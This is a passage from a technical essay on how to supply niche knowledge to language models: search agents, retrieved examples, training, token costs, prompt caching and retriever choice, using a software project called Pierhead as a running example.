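Results for GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on 100 of the questions support this:

| Search tools | Average tool calls | Relevant documents found (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 19 | 42.8 | 32 |
| Dense retriever | 18 | 56.7 | 45 |
| grep and reading files | 19 | not reported | 61 |
| All file commands | 35 | 28.0 | 73 |

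With access to all file commands, the agent found half as many of the relevant documents as with the dense retriever, but it answered far more questions. It usually found at least one relevant document and could then look up exact names, check details and follow leads from it. Part of the advantage may come from being able to open a file, since Li and colleagues describe retrievers as typically returning short extracts. The surrounding software also differed between the two kinds of agent. A fairer comparison would let the agent with the dense retriever read whole files too.

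Li and colleagues report even larger leads on six sets of factual questions, where Sonnet 4.6 with file commands averaged 83.0 per cent and the best retrieval agent averaged 52.3. These leads are weaker evidence for the method, because the retrieval agent used a model with 14 billion weights and Sonnet probably knew many of the answers already.

The approach works poorly on very large collections. On a sample of 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions, doubling the collection to 200,000 documents raised the average number of tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9 and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. With 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5 per cent, and the model reached the call limit on 20 of the questions. A search for a common word returns more irrelevant lines as the collection grows, whereas an index ranks the results before the model reads them. Pierhead's collection would be far smaller than those tested.

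An agent also has to know what to look for, which is a more important limitation for niche tasks. It can easily search for "Kestrel", but nothing in the child-fares change would prompt it to search for a rule about money. It could read recent entries and notice the pattern, as it would with retrieved examples, but these benchmarks test whether agents can find facts and documents, not conventions.

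### Choosing for a particular task

Frequent changes to the knowledge are the strongest reason not to train. If Pierhead renamed "watch", it could edit the guide in a minute and correct old entries with a short program, but a model trained on the old entries would keep writing "watch" until someone retrained it. Retrieval needs an updated index, while a full prompt or an agent can use the new files immediately.

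How well each method works depends on the amount of text. Putting whole documents in the context works well at a few thousand tokens, but the advantage of including more text fades somewhere in the tens of thousands, at least with the models tested. Retrieval can handle far larger collections. Search agents do well with 100,000 documents but much worse with several times that number. Training on more documents requires more computation to preserve what the model learned from earlier ones.

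Training becomes more worthwhile as the number of queries grows, because most of the work comes before the first query and prompts can then be very short. A prompt with Pierhead's whole history would contain 400,000 tokens even when the task is to write a one-line description, a thousand times as many as ten retrieved entries of 40 tokens each. An agent that searches may need dozens of steps for one answer, which is reasonable for a rare, difficult question but excessive for every small correction.

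These considerations give the following starting points. The thresholds are rough, since they come from tasks quite unlike Pierhead's.

| Situation | Method the evidence favours | At Pierhead |
|---|---|---|
| The text is at most about 8,000 tokens long | Put all of it in the prompt | The contributors' guide and the list of release words |
| The conventions appear in thousands of past cases | Retrieve the closest cases; if the model accepts long prompts, also test a large fixed set | About ten entries for similar code changes |
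| One fact lies somewhere in long documentation | Retrieve passages and keep their original order | The page that explains Kestrel |
| The answer takes several searches, and there are no more than about 100,000 documents | Let the model search the files | A change whose effect on passengers is unclear |
| The weights are open, the knowledge is stable and queries are very frequent | Train the habits into the model, but still retrieve facts | The format of the line, if the project runs its own model |
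| The knowledge changes every few weeks | Avoid training | A new or renamed release word |

Pierhead could combine several rows by putting the guide at the start of every prompt, adding ten retrieved entries after it, and letting the model search the files when a change names a component not explained in the prompt. Before adding search, its developers should check how many wrong release words occur on changes that name components like Kestrel. If most errors occur on ordinary changes to fares, better precedents would help more than search.

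## What retrieval adds to the bill and what it saves

A paid service charges for every token a model reads and every token it writes. Pierhead would pay for the guide, the retrieved entries and any search results each time it asked for a description. Sending ten retrieved entries costs more than sending only an instruction, but less than sending the project's whole history.

### The price of a run

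For *q* queries, the total cost is

$$\text{cost}=q\,\big[\,p_{\text{in}}\,(t+ke)+p_{\text{out}}\,o+s\,\big]+B$$

Each prompt contains a query of *t* tokens and *k* examples of *e* tokens each, and the model's answer has *o* tokens. The prices per input and output token are *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub>, one search costs *s*, and building the store costs *B*.

Suppose Pierhead wants descriptions of 2,000 code changes. Each change is 300 tokens long, each description is 100 tokens, and each prompt includes five retrieved examples of 400 tokens each. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, at 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens. The changes total 600,000 tokens and cost 4.80 dollars, and the descriptions total 200,000 tokens and cost 8 dollars. The examples add four million input tokens, which cost 32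 dollars.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and lower ones for GPT-6.2 Sol. All amounts are in dollars, and the table excludes the cost of storing and searching the examples.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Run without examples | Run with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 12.80 | 44.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 12.80 | 44.80 |
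| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 3.20 | 11.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

The examples multiply the bill by 3.5 in every row, because all four models charge five times as much for output as for input. With that price ratio, the factor is

$$1+\frac{ke}{t+5o}$$

Retrieved examples add a smaller percentage to the bill as answers get longer. With 2,000-token answers, the same examples would raise it by only 19 per cent. Reasoning before the answer has the same effect, since Google, for example, charges the output price for reasoning tokens. At Fable's prices, 1,000 reasoning tokens per query would add 80 dollars to the run, two and a half times the cost of the examples.

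Each output token saved therefore pays for five tokens of examples. If the five examples shortened each output by 400 tokens, they would add nothing to the total cost. A one-line description is too short to allow that saving, but it could happen with a model that reasons at length or explains too much, as the models in Makharev and Ivanov's experiment did until they saw examples.

Prices change quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the previous version at 10 and 50 dollars, and at those prices the run with examples would have cost 56 dollars. Anthropic also halves both current prices for customers who can wait for their results, which reduces the cost of the run to 22.40 dollars.

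### Building and searching the store

The store itself costs very little at this scale. OpenAI charges 13 cents per million tokens for *text-embedding-3-large* and 2 cents for a smaller encoder. If Pierhead's store holds 10,000 entries of 400 tokens, embedding them once with the larger encoder costs 52 cents, and embedding the 2,000 new changes costs another 8 cents.

Searching is nearly free on the project's own computer, but a hosted search can cost more than the answering model. OpenAI charges 2.50 dollars per 1,000 calls for its file search, or 5 dollars for the run, a modest addition to 44.80 dollars. With GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, all the tokens in the run would cost 28 cents at OpenAI's discounted Flex rate, which the company is phasing out, so the search would cost 18 times as much as the model. Anyone using a cheap model at volume has good reason to run BM25 or a small encoder locally.

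### Prompt caching

Prompt caching is a discount for text that the service has already processed. A language model's internal results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 8,000 tokens, the results for those tokens are identical, so the service can store and reuse them. It has to compute everything from the first differing token onward, even if later parts of the prompts match.

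Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the input price to store it for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most of its models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. With five-minute storage on Fable 5.2, two requests that use the same text cost 1.275 times the price of processing it once, compared with twice the price without caching. OpenAI's pricing for GPT-6.2 Astra is similar, but it stores text for 30 minutes or 12 hours and charges a twentieth of the input price for reads. Google adds an hourly storage charge.

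Retrieved examples usually differ from one query to the next, so they get no discount. What the developer can control is whether they also spoil the discount for the rest of the prompt. Suppose each of the 2,000 prompts to Fable also contains an 8,000-token contributors' guide:

| Arrangement of the prompt | Cost of the run (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Any order, no caching | 172.80 |
| Guide first and cached, then the retrieved examples and the new change | 48.08 |
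| Retrieved examples first, then the guide and the new change, all written to the cache | 214.00 |

In the second row, the service reads the guide from the cache for nearly every request. In the third, each prompt starts differently, so the service stores 10,300 tokens every time and never reuses them.

The figures in the second row are for requests that arrive steadily. If a project made one change an hour, the five-minute cache would expire between requests, and the project would pay the 25 per cent surcharge each time without saving anything. With OpenAI's 12-hour option, sending the guide for eight changes in a working day would cost about 18 cents, compared with 51 cents without caching.

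Caching also weakens the case for choosing examples by similarity. If Pierhead used the same five examples in every prompt, they would cost 82 cents over the whole run on Fable instead of 32 dollars. Five retrieved examples cost as much as about 200 fixed ones read from the cache.

In the comparison by Bertsch and colleagues, 4,000 tokens of retrieved examples usually beat 80,000 tokens of random ones. At Fable's prices, however, the shorter prompt costs twice as much per query, 3.2 cents against 1.6, because the retrieved examples change with each query while the random ones can be cached. On Haiku, which has a smaller cache discount, the long prompt would cost twice as much as the short one, and prompts of more than 100,000 tokens are charged at five times the usual rates. Pierhead's whole history, at 400,000 tokens, would cost 8 cents per query on Fable even from the cache, 25 times as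 much as ten retrieved entries of 40 tokens each.

Agents that run their own searches benefit most from caching, because each call to the model repeats the conversation so far. If an agent makes *n* calls and each adds *a* tokens to an opening prompt of *t* tokens, it sends

$$nt+\frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens in total. With 20 calls, 500 tokens added each time and a 300-token opening, that is 101,000 tokens, or 81 cents on Fable. Caching can cut this to about 12 cents, since each call begins with everything the previous one contained. A single prompt with five retrieved examples has less than 2 cents' worth of input.

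### Retrieval in place of longer text

Retrieval can save money on long documents because a few relevant passages replace the whole text. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) tested this on NovelQA, a set of about 2,300 questions on 88 novels. The researchers gave GPT-4 either the entire novel or, for each question, the ten 1,000-character passages that matched it best. With retrieval, the model answered 67.89 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, at a total cost of 52.80 dollars. With whole novels, it answered 67.81 per cent correctly, for 99.80 dollars. The researchers ran each test only once, so the accuracies are effectively equal.

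These figures are out of date, since they come from an old model at May 2024 prices. Even at the time, they understated how much retrieval would save an ordinary reader. NovelQA puts all the questions about a novel into one prompt, so about 26 questions share the cost of processing the book. Readers tend to ask one question at a time, and without retrieval the model would have to process the novel again for each. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that asking the questions separately would have cost about 2,590 dollars, 49 times as much as retrieval. For a single question about a new novel, they estimate that the ratio would be about 22, including the cost of embedding the book.

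Caching now closes much of that gap. At Fable's rates, the first question about a novel would cost 1.25 times the normal price of processing it, and each of the other 25 would cost a fortieth of the normal price. The total would be less than the price of two full readings instead of 26, which would have reduced the 2,590 dollars to roughly 185. Retrieval would still be three to four times cheaper. If a reader asked only one question a day, the cache would expire between questions and the older comparison would apply.

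Another historical test shows that retrieval can raise the bill. *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (Wornow, Lozano and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to decide whether 86 patients met 13 entry criteria for a medical trial. Each patient had two to five sets of clinical notes. The researchers tried four ways of dividing the work into prompts, then added to three of them a small retriever that passed on only the best-matching chunks of up to 512 tokens. The table reports micro-F1, an F1 score that pools the decisions on all the criteria.

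| What each prompt contained | Cost with full notes (dollars) | Micro-F1 with full notes | Tokens with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria, all notes | 74.77 | 0.90 | About half |
| All criteria, one note | 133.08 | 0.93 | More than with full notes, once the chunks outnumbered the notes |
| One criterion, all notes | 780.99 | 0.92 | About a third |
| One criterion, one note | 1,021.65 | 0.92 | Not tested |

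The savings in the last column came with some loss of accuracy. With a half or a third of the tokens, GPT-4 beat the best earlier system on Macro-F1, which gives every criterion equal weight, but scored slightly below it on Micro-F1. The paper's abstract reports a smaller saving, of up to a third of the tokens.

Retrieval raised the cost in the second row because each chunk went into a separate prompt, which repeated the instructions and the 13 criteria. By a rough calculation from the paper's totals, each call used about 2,200 tokens for the instructions, criteria and answer, and 1,300 for the note. Ten separate chunks would use nearly 27,000 tokens per patient, compared with about 15,000 for the full notes. Today a developer could cache the instructions, which would remove most of the extra cost. The division of work into prompts affected the bill far more than retrieval did, changing it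 by a factor of nearly 14 with little effect on Micro-F1.

### Paying for text the model does not need

Retrieved text is wasted if the model would have given the same answer without it, and it can also lower accuracy. When Wornow and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt in the second row, the prompts became about 2.45 times as long and accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to the large amount of irrelevant text in a clinical note. An example from Pierhead's records is much shorter and easier to follow, but a long code change could also lower accuracy.

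One remedy is to decide for each query how much to retrieve, much as the popularity threshold does for obscure facts. Mishra (2026), in *Cost-Aware Query Routing in RAG*, tested a router that chooses among no passages, three, five and ten. For each option *b*, it computes

$$U_b=0.6\,Q_b-0.2\,L_b-0.2\,C_b$$

and takes the highest value. *Q* is the expected quality of the answer, *L* the expected delay and *C* the expected number of tokens, with the last two on a scale from 0 to 1. Mishra set the starting estimates of quality by hand, and the router adjusts them according to the length of the question and the number of question words in it.

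| Passages retrieved | Average tokens per query | Quality (word overlap with a reference) |
|---|---|---|
| Router's choice | 252.4 | 0.80 |
| None | 249.9 | 0.80 |
| Always three | 197.3 | 0.82 |
| Always five | 239.5 | 0.82 |
| Always ten | 343.2 | 0.81 |

Mishra emphasises that the router used 26 per cent fewer tokens than always retrieving ten passages. But it used 28 per cent more than always retrieving three, with no gain in quality, so the simplest policy worked best. Retrieving nothing used more tokens than retrieving three passages, evidently because GPT-3.5 wrote longer answers without them. The difference in money would be even greater, since output tokens cost more than input tokens.

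The test used only 28 questions and a collection of 15 sentences, so ten passages made up two-thirds of the collection. It was too small to establish whether routing works in general, but it does show how crude signals can misroute questions. The router retrieved ten passages for "What is FAISS used for?", a simple question about a search program, and none for a request to derive an explanation of the router's own design, which GPT-3.5 could not have known.

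A different approach is to spend money once on finding shorter examples. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by modifying DSPy, a program that selects solved examples for a prompt by testing which ones improve accuracy. Their version also tried to keep the number of tokens low. They compared it with the original DSPy on questions that require finding two or more Wikipedia articles. With GPT-3.5, the cost per question was 53 per cent lower at similar accuracy, and with a Llama 3 model it was 41 per cent lower. The savings covered the cost of the extra searching after about 1,350 questions. These examples stay the same for every query, so with today's services they would also qualify for the cache discount.

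### When the retriever is itself a large model

A retriever can also be too expensive for what it adds. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 retrievers on BRIGHT, a benchmark where the right document may share few words with the question, so finding it takes reasoning. The first ten results were scored with nDCG@10, which gives a relevant document 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. The score is the total as a percentage of the best possible total.

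| Retriever | Weights | nDCG@10 | Time to index about 1.3 million documents | Time per query (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 14.5 | 4 minutes | 62 |
| SBERT | 110 million | 14.9 | 34 minutes | 12 |
| E5-Mistral | 7 billion | 17.9 | 40 hours | 231 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 7 billion | 23.3 | 32 hours | 209 |
| Diver | 4 billion | 29.4 | 6 hours | 28 |

E5-Mistral scored 3.4 points higher than BM25 but took 662 times as long to index the documents. Diver, a smaller model trained for questions that need reasoning, was better and faster than the two larger models. Combining BM25's scores with those of BGE, a small dense retriever, raised BGE's score from 13.7 to 17.2, almost level with E5-Mistral. Combining them with GTE-Qwen2's scores made GTE-Qwen2 worse.

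Indexing a niche store need not take long. At E5-Mistral's speed, Pierhead's 10,000 entries would take about 13 minutes, and the researchers measured that speed by processing documents one at a time, which is slower than necessary. Large retrievers also did much better on long documents. On the tasks where Abdallah and colleagues could search whole web pages instead of short extracts, E5-Mistral scored 44.2 and BM25 27.8, although the two had been level on the extracts. The study evaluated only the list of retrieved documents, so it doesn't show whether better search produces better answers.

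A language model can also rewrite the query before the search. BM25's score rose from 14.5 to 27.0 when GPT-4 expanded the queries, and the search took 14 milliseconds longer. The paper calls such improvements free for several small retrievers, but its figures appear to leave out the model call that writes the new query. GPT-4's versions averaged about 745 tokens. If Fable wrote that much for each of Pierhead's 2,000 changes, the output alone would cost about 60 dollars, nearly twice as much as the five examples. Haiku would do it for 75 cents, if its rewriting were good enough. Rewriting also lowered scores on competition mathematics and coding problems, where the original question was already precise.

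Abdallah and colleagues found that a retriever's top score is a weak indicator of whether the search has succeeded, which makes it hard to include examples only when they are likely to be good. BM25's top score was among the most informative, but given one successful and one failed search, it would score the successful one higher only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

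### A cheap model with examples or a costly one without

The run costs 56 cents on Haiku with five examples, less than a twentieth of the $12.80 it costs on Fable without any. Pierhead could put about 158 examples in each Haiku prompt before the costs were equal. It is harder to say whether Haiku's descriptions would be as good.

In Do and colleagues' tests on recent facts, GPT-5 mini with retrieved documents easily beat GPT-5 working from memory. The documents supplied facts, so the tests don't show whether retrieval would help a smaller model as much with a community's conventions.

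Moderation is closer to a test of conventions. In the scores Mazzoni and Failla report for Reddit comments, Jev with past decisions roughly ties with GPT-5.2 without any, although Jev's higher scores came when it had fewer possible answers to choose from.

*Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (Glenn and Samuel, 2026) gives indirect evidence, with a full account of costs. The tasks were database queries that need some judgement, such as finding the favourable film reviews in a table. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model running on a single graphics card, cost 0.58 dollars over the whole benchmark, while existing systems using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cost 226.64 dollars on average. The small model's system won or tied 57 per cent of the time. It did well on text but worse on images and sound.

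Each prompt contained one solved example, which the system chose to match the type of answer required, not the content of the case. Much of the saving also came from software that avoided unnecessary calls, for instance by processing repeated values only once. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already a fairly cheap model, so the result does not show that Gemma could replace a more expensive one like Fable.

None of these three experiments compares a cheap model that is given retrieved examples of a group's work with an expensive model that is not, and reports what each costs. The results make it plausible that examples can help the cheap model perform as well as the expensive one when the main difficulty is a simple convention, such as Pierhead's money rule, but they give no reason to expect this when the cheap model also misunderstands the code.

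The cost of mistakes may matter more to a buyer than the price of tokens. If an error costs *r* dollars to correct, the costly model is worth its price when

$$(a_2-a_1)\,r>c_2-c_1$$

where *a*<sub>2</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are its accuracy and its cost per query, and *a*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> are those of the cheap model. Suppose a Pierhead developer takes a minute to correct a wrong description, and a minute of the developer's time costs 50 cents. Fable without examples costs about 0.6 cents more per query than Haiku with them, so it pays for itself if it is right just 1.2 percentage points more often. Adding five examples to Fable's prompt costs 1.6 cents per query and pays if accuracy rises by 3.2 points. On Haiku, a rise of 0.04 points is enough.

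The balance between cost and savings changes when nobody corrects each output. A forum that screened two million comments of the same length would pay $560 for Haiku with examples, $12,800 for Fable without them and $44,800 for Fable with them. The forum would have to decide how much a few more correct removals were worth.

Pierhead can measure the difference. Running 200 past changes through both models, with and without examples, would cost about 6 dollars and would probably reveal a gap of ten points, but not a gap of one or two. Running all 2,000 changes under the same four conditions would cost 58 dollars and produce 8,000 descriptions. A program could compare the models' release words with the maintainers' own, but having a developer check every description, at 50 cents each, would cost 4,000 dollars.

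## Why costly models are often tested with one retriever

The 58-dollar test of Fable and Haiku uses a single retriever. To find out which of four retrievers works best with each model, Pierhead would need a full grid, which tests every answering model with every retriever. Researchers often skip most of these combinations. They compare retrievers on a cheap or open model, or by search quality alone, and then run the costly model only with the best retriever.

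*An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Orbach, Eytan and colleagues, 2025) calls it "common practice" to tune a system's stages in the order they run, starting with retrieval. The open-source tool described in *AutoRAG* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does this automatically, settling each stage before moving on to the next. With ten retrievers and ten answering models, this takes 20 trials, while testing every pair would take 100. According to *Faster, Cheaper, Better* (Barker and colleagues, 2025), people rarely tune whole systems at once because there are too many combinations, the scores are noisy and each evaluation is expensive.

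### From medicine to product reviews

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 7,663 multiple-choice questions, using five text collections and six retrieval methods (four retrievers and two ways of merging their rankings). Only GPT-3.5 was tested with every retrieval method on every collection, and Xiong and colleagues chose it because it gained the most from retrieval. With retrieval, the other five models, including GPT-4, ran only on the largest collection with the merged rankings of all four retrievers. Counting the runs without retrieval, the study covered 41 of 186 possible combinations. Xiong and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "much more expensive" than the other models, which presumably explains why they tested it so narrowly.

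The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two OpenAI models.

| Question set | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with retrieval | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (exams) | 72.9 | 75.5 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| MedQA-US (exams) | 65.0 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| MedMCQA (exams) | 55.3 | 58.0 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| PubMedQA (research) | 36.0 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 70.6 |
| BioASQ (research) | 74.3 | 90.3 | 84.3 | 92.6 |

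Retrieval lowered GPT-4's score on all three sets of exam questions, and the drop on MedMCQA is too large to be chance. GPT-4's training may have covered the material well enough that it needed no passages, or the particular 32 passages retrieved for each question may have led it to wrong answers. Testing a second retriever or a shorter list of passages would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

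Price doesn't explain every case in which models are tested with one retriever. In *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026) compared three retrieval encoders on 200 questions about Cambodian telecoms documents. The best, BGE-M3, put the right chunk among its first three results for 28.5 per cent of questions, compared with 17.5 and 13.5 per cent for the others. They then tested five answering models with BGE-M3 alone. All five were open models with seven to nine billion weights that ran on the team's own machine, so the team paid no per-token fees. Ros and colleagues conclude that the choice of retriever has a substantial effect on the final answers. This is plausible given how often the search failed, but they didn't test it, because they measured answers with only one retriever.

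*Personalized Graph-Based Retrieval for Large Language Models* (2025) tests something closer to a niche convention, since the task is to write text such as review titles as a particular user would. The paper compares BM25 with Contriever on two inexpensive models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Its comparison of GPT-4o-mini with o1, a reasoning model, uses only BM25 with four retrieved items. With Llama, BM25 led Contriever on the short writing tasks by at most 0.007 on overlap scores that run from 0 to 1, which is a weak reason to drop Contriever.

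Other researchers use a single retriever from the start. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports results for twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which all received the same five chunks for each question. *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses one configuration for all its models, which are open and small enough to fit in a fixed amount of graphics memory. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) does the reverse, comparing 13 retrievers in a test where the same cheap model, GPT-5-mini, runs the searches.

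### Other ways to spend less on the costly model

Researchers can also keep the costly model for the hardest part. In *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), BM25 found 100 passages for each query, GPT-3.5 reordered them, and GPT-4 then reordered only the top 30. GPT-4 read 20 passages at a time and moved along the list in steps of ten, so 100 passages would take nine calls and 30 took two. Using GPT-4 for only the top 30 reduced the price from 59.6 to 9.8 cents per query.

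The researchers checked this shortcut against the full procedure on 43 queries. GPT-4 scored 75.6 on nDCG@10 when it reordered all 100 passages and 73.6 when it reordered only GPT-3.5's top 30, while GPT-3.5 alone scored 65.8. The shortcut therefore kept about four-fifths of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. The first search still mattered a great deal, since shuffling BM25's results before GPT-3.5 reordered them lowered its score from 65.8 to 25.2.

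A similar system in *GAR-meets-RAG Paradigm for Zero-Shot Information Retrieval* (2023) made about 320 calls to GPT-3.5 and nine to GPT-4 for each query. The nine GPT-4 calls accounted for $0.54 of the $1.02 total cost.

Researchers can also save money by testing a model on fewer items. In SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems reported in software projects, a model must edit the code so that the project's tests pass. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 on a random quarter of the tasks "due to budget constraints". It solved about 1.3 per cent of those tasks when given the files that needed editing. That is seven or eight tasks out of roughly 574, too few for a precise score.

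BM25 was the only real retriever in that study because Jimenez and colleagues judged dense retrieval unsuitable for such long problem descriptions and code files. They also tested an oracle condition, in which Claude 2, the best model in the original test, solved 4.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 1.96 per cent with BM25.

*CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) extended that idea to ten answering models, running each with no documents and with the right ones. This takes 20 runs, while testing each model with ten retrievers would take 100. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, the right files raised GPT-4o's score from 2.3 to 30.7 per cent and Llama 3 8B's from 0.0 to 0.3 per cent. Comparing the two conditions shows for which models the choice of retriever could matter, but not which retriever is best.

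### The case for one strong setting

Most of these studies measure how well the best available system can do, which requires only one strong setting. A company that installs a system will install one retriever, so it has little use for scores with weaker ones. Giving all the answering models the same text also makes comparisons between them fairer, because differences in the results must then come from the models.

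Money also goes further on test items. Suppose a budget covers 2,000 answers from a costly model that is right about 70 per cent of the time. If all the answers come from one setting, the margin of error is about two points either way. Dividing them among four retrievers leaves 500 answers each and a margin of four points. (Using the same questions for each retriever makes the comparison between them sharper, though not the individual scores.)

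Testing every retriever on the costly model also has a statistical drawback. If a team runs four equally good retrievers on the same 2,000 test items and reports the highest score, luck alone can inflate that score by up to about a point. The team can avoid this by choosing the retriever beforehand on other data.

Testing with only one retriever does little harm if a better one could barely change the result. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) estimates the possible gain for one specialist task, choosing codes from a classification used by family doctors. All 33 models worked from the same search engine's results. The researchers then recalculated the scores using only the cases where the search had found a relevant code. The largest improvement was about 4 per cent, and the three best models gained between 2 and 4 per cent. This check needs no further model calls,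 so almost anyone who tests one retriever could add it. However, excluding failed searches also removes harder cases, and the check ignores the effect of better-ordered or less distracting results.

Choosing a retriever by search quality alone requires a search score that predicts good answers. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) describes settings chosen by one such score alone, but only after a comparison showed which search measure tracked answer quality most closely. The comparison is worthwhile because *Evaluating the Retrieval Component in LLM-Based Question Answering Systems* (2024) reports that recall, a standard search measure, was not strongly correlated with a score based on the answers.

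I find this defence of testing with one retriever convincing when the claim is only about how well one system performs. The GPT-4 exam results show that it fails when a paper concludes that retrieval does or doesn't help the costly model. It also depends on the retriever that worked best with the cheap model being a good choice for the costly one.

### Limits of a black-box model

Even if the costly model were free, testing several retrievers would take time, because services limit how much text a customer can send per minute. At a hypothetical limit of 100,000 tokens per minute, Pierhead's 2,000 changes with examples would take 46 minutes for one retriever and about three hours for four. The medical benchmark would take much longer. With 32 passages per question, averaging 221 tokens each, one run on the largest collection contains about 54 million tokens of retrieved text. That run would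 take nine hours, and testing all six retrieval methods would take more than two days.

The model version behind a name can also change. Some of the model names in the financial comparison were aliases for whatever version the provider was serving at the time, and the model listed as Gemini 3 Pro had the identifier of a Gemini 3.1 Pro preview. *GATEAU* (2024) records which dated version the name "GPT-4" referred to in August 2024, so that its scores would be comparable with earlier ones. If a team tests one retriever in March and another in June, an update to the model could cause the difference in their scores. Running fewer combinations in quick succession reduces that risk. But once an owner withdraws a version, nobody can test the remaining combinations on it.

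A model's built-in search can also expose the answers to a test. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) asked models to predict benchmark results from a description of the experiment. The researchers first let GPT-5 use its own web search, but an audit found that this made about 70 per cent of the source papers identifiable. They then switched to a single retriever that excluded those papers, which kept the answers out of the prompt.

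The black box also withholds information that some methods need to adapt a retriever to a particular model. One such method is REPLUG, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) discuss in *ARL2*. It compares two sets of probabilities over the candidate texts *d* for an input *x* with the known answer *y*:

$$P(d\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(d,x)/\gamma}}{\sum_{d'}e^{s(d',x)/\gamma}}\qquad\qquad Q(d\mid x,y)=\frac{e^{p(y\mid d,x)/\beta}}{\sum_{d'}e^{p(y\mid d',x)/\beta}}$$

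*P* is computed from the retriever's similarity score *s*, and *Q* from *p*, the probability that the answering model gives the correct answer when *d* is in the prompt. The constants *γ* and *β* control how strongly each set favours its top candidates. Training adjusts the retriever to bring *P* closer to *Q*.

Suppose the language model gives Pierhead's accepted description of the child-fares change a probability of 0.3 when the refund entry is in the prompt and 0.1 when the legend box is there instead. If these are the only candidates and *β* is 0.1, *Q* is 0.88 for the refund entry and 0.12 for the legend box. If the retriever had scored the legend box higher because of the word "round", training would teach it to score the refund entry higher.

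REPLUG doesn't need access to a model's weights, but it does need the probability the model assigns to an answer it didn't write, which a service that returns only the model's own text doesn't provide. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* reports that some earlier methods of ranking passages could not be used with GPT-4 for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues worked around this by asking ChatGPT whether a passage fully, partly or does not support an answer, and collected 100,000 training cases. To save money, they used the retriever to label further questions of the kinds it was already confident about, and used ChatGPT only for the rest. Few teams would repeat this for every model they test, because it is easier to train one retriever, perhaps with an open model's probabilities, and use it with all of them.

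### The price of a full grid

The price ratio between costly and cheap models has not changed much. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (2023) reports that GPT-4 costs 60 to 100 times as much as GPT-3.5, and Fable costs 80 times as much as Haiku. However, a researcher's budget has to cover the total price, which is modest for a small task. Testing only the best of *r* retrievers on the costly model saves (*r* − 1)*c*, where *c* is the price of one run on that model.

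The table applies this to four retrievers and Pierhead's 2,000 changes on Fable. Both designs include one run without retrieval. The agent is the one from the earlier calculation, with 20 calls per change and caching. Its row excludes the price of its output.

| Kind of run | Winner only (dollars) | All four retrievers (dollars) | Saving (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per change | 57.60 | 192.00 | 134.40 |
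| One call, at half price for delayed results | 28.80 | 96.00 | 67.20 |
| One call with 1,000 reasoning tokens | 217.60 | 592.00 | 374.40 |
| Agent with 20 calls per change | about 253 | about 973 | about 720 |

The saving in the first row would pay for four and a half hours of a developer's time at 50 cents a minute, which is a weak reason for a funded research group to leave out three retrievers. Running all four retrievers and the baseline on Haiku as well would add only 2.40 dollars, so nearly all the money spent on the grid goes to the costly model.

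The argument from price gets stronger as the experiment grows. Twenty models at Fable's prices would turn 134 dollars into nearly 2,700. Long prompts have a similar effect even with one call per question. At Fable's rates, the retrieved text in one run of the medical benchmark would cost about 434 dollars, and the other five retrieval methods would add almost 2,200. (The paper gives its total as over 1.8 trillion prompt tokens, but its other figures point to about 1.8 billion.)

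Having a developer check every description would again cost far more than the model, at 5,000 dollars for all five conditions or 2,000 for just the best one and the baseline. *GPT-FinRE* (2023) used retrieved examples to identify relations in financial text. A program could score its benchmark, but *GPT-FinRE* still ran only four main experiments because of limited access to OpenAI's models and their cost.

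Researchers can test a few combinations of models and search settings instead of running a full grid or using a single retriever. Orbach and colleagues ran all 162 combinations of three answering models, three encoders and several search settings on five sets of questions. Trying about ten combinations was enough to match the result of the full grid, even when they picked the ten at random. Tuning the search first took more attempts than choosing the answering model first, and it required more work at the start because each new search setting needed a new index. The three answering models were all open and of similar size, so the experiment did not include a costly model.

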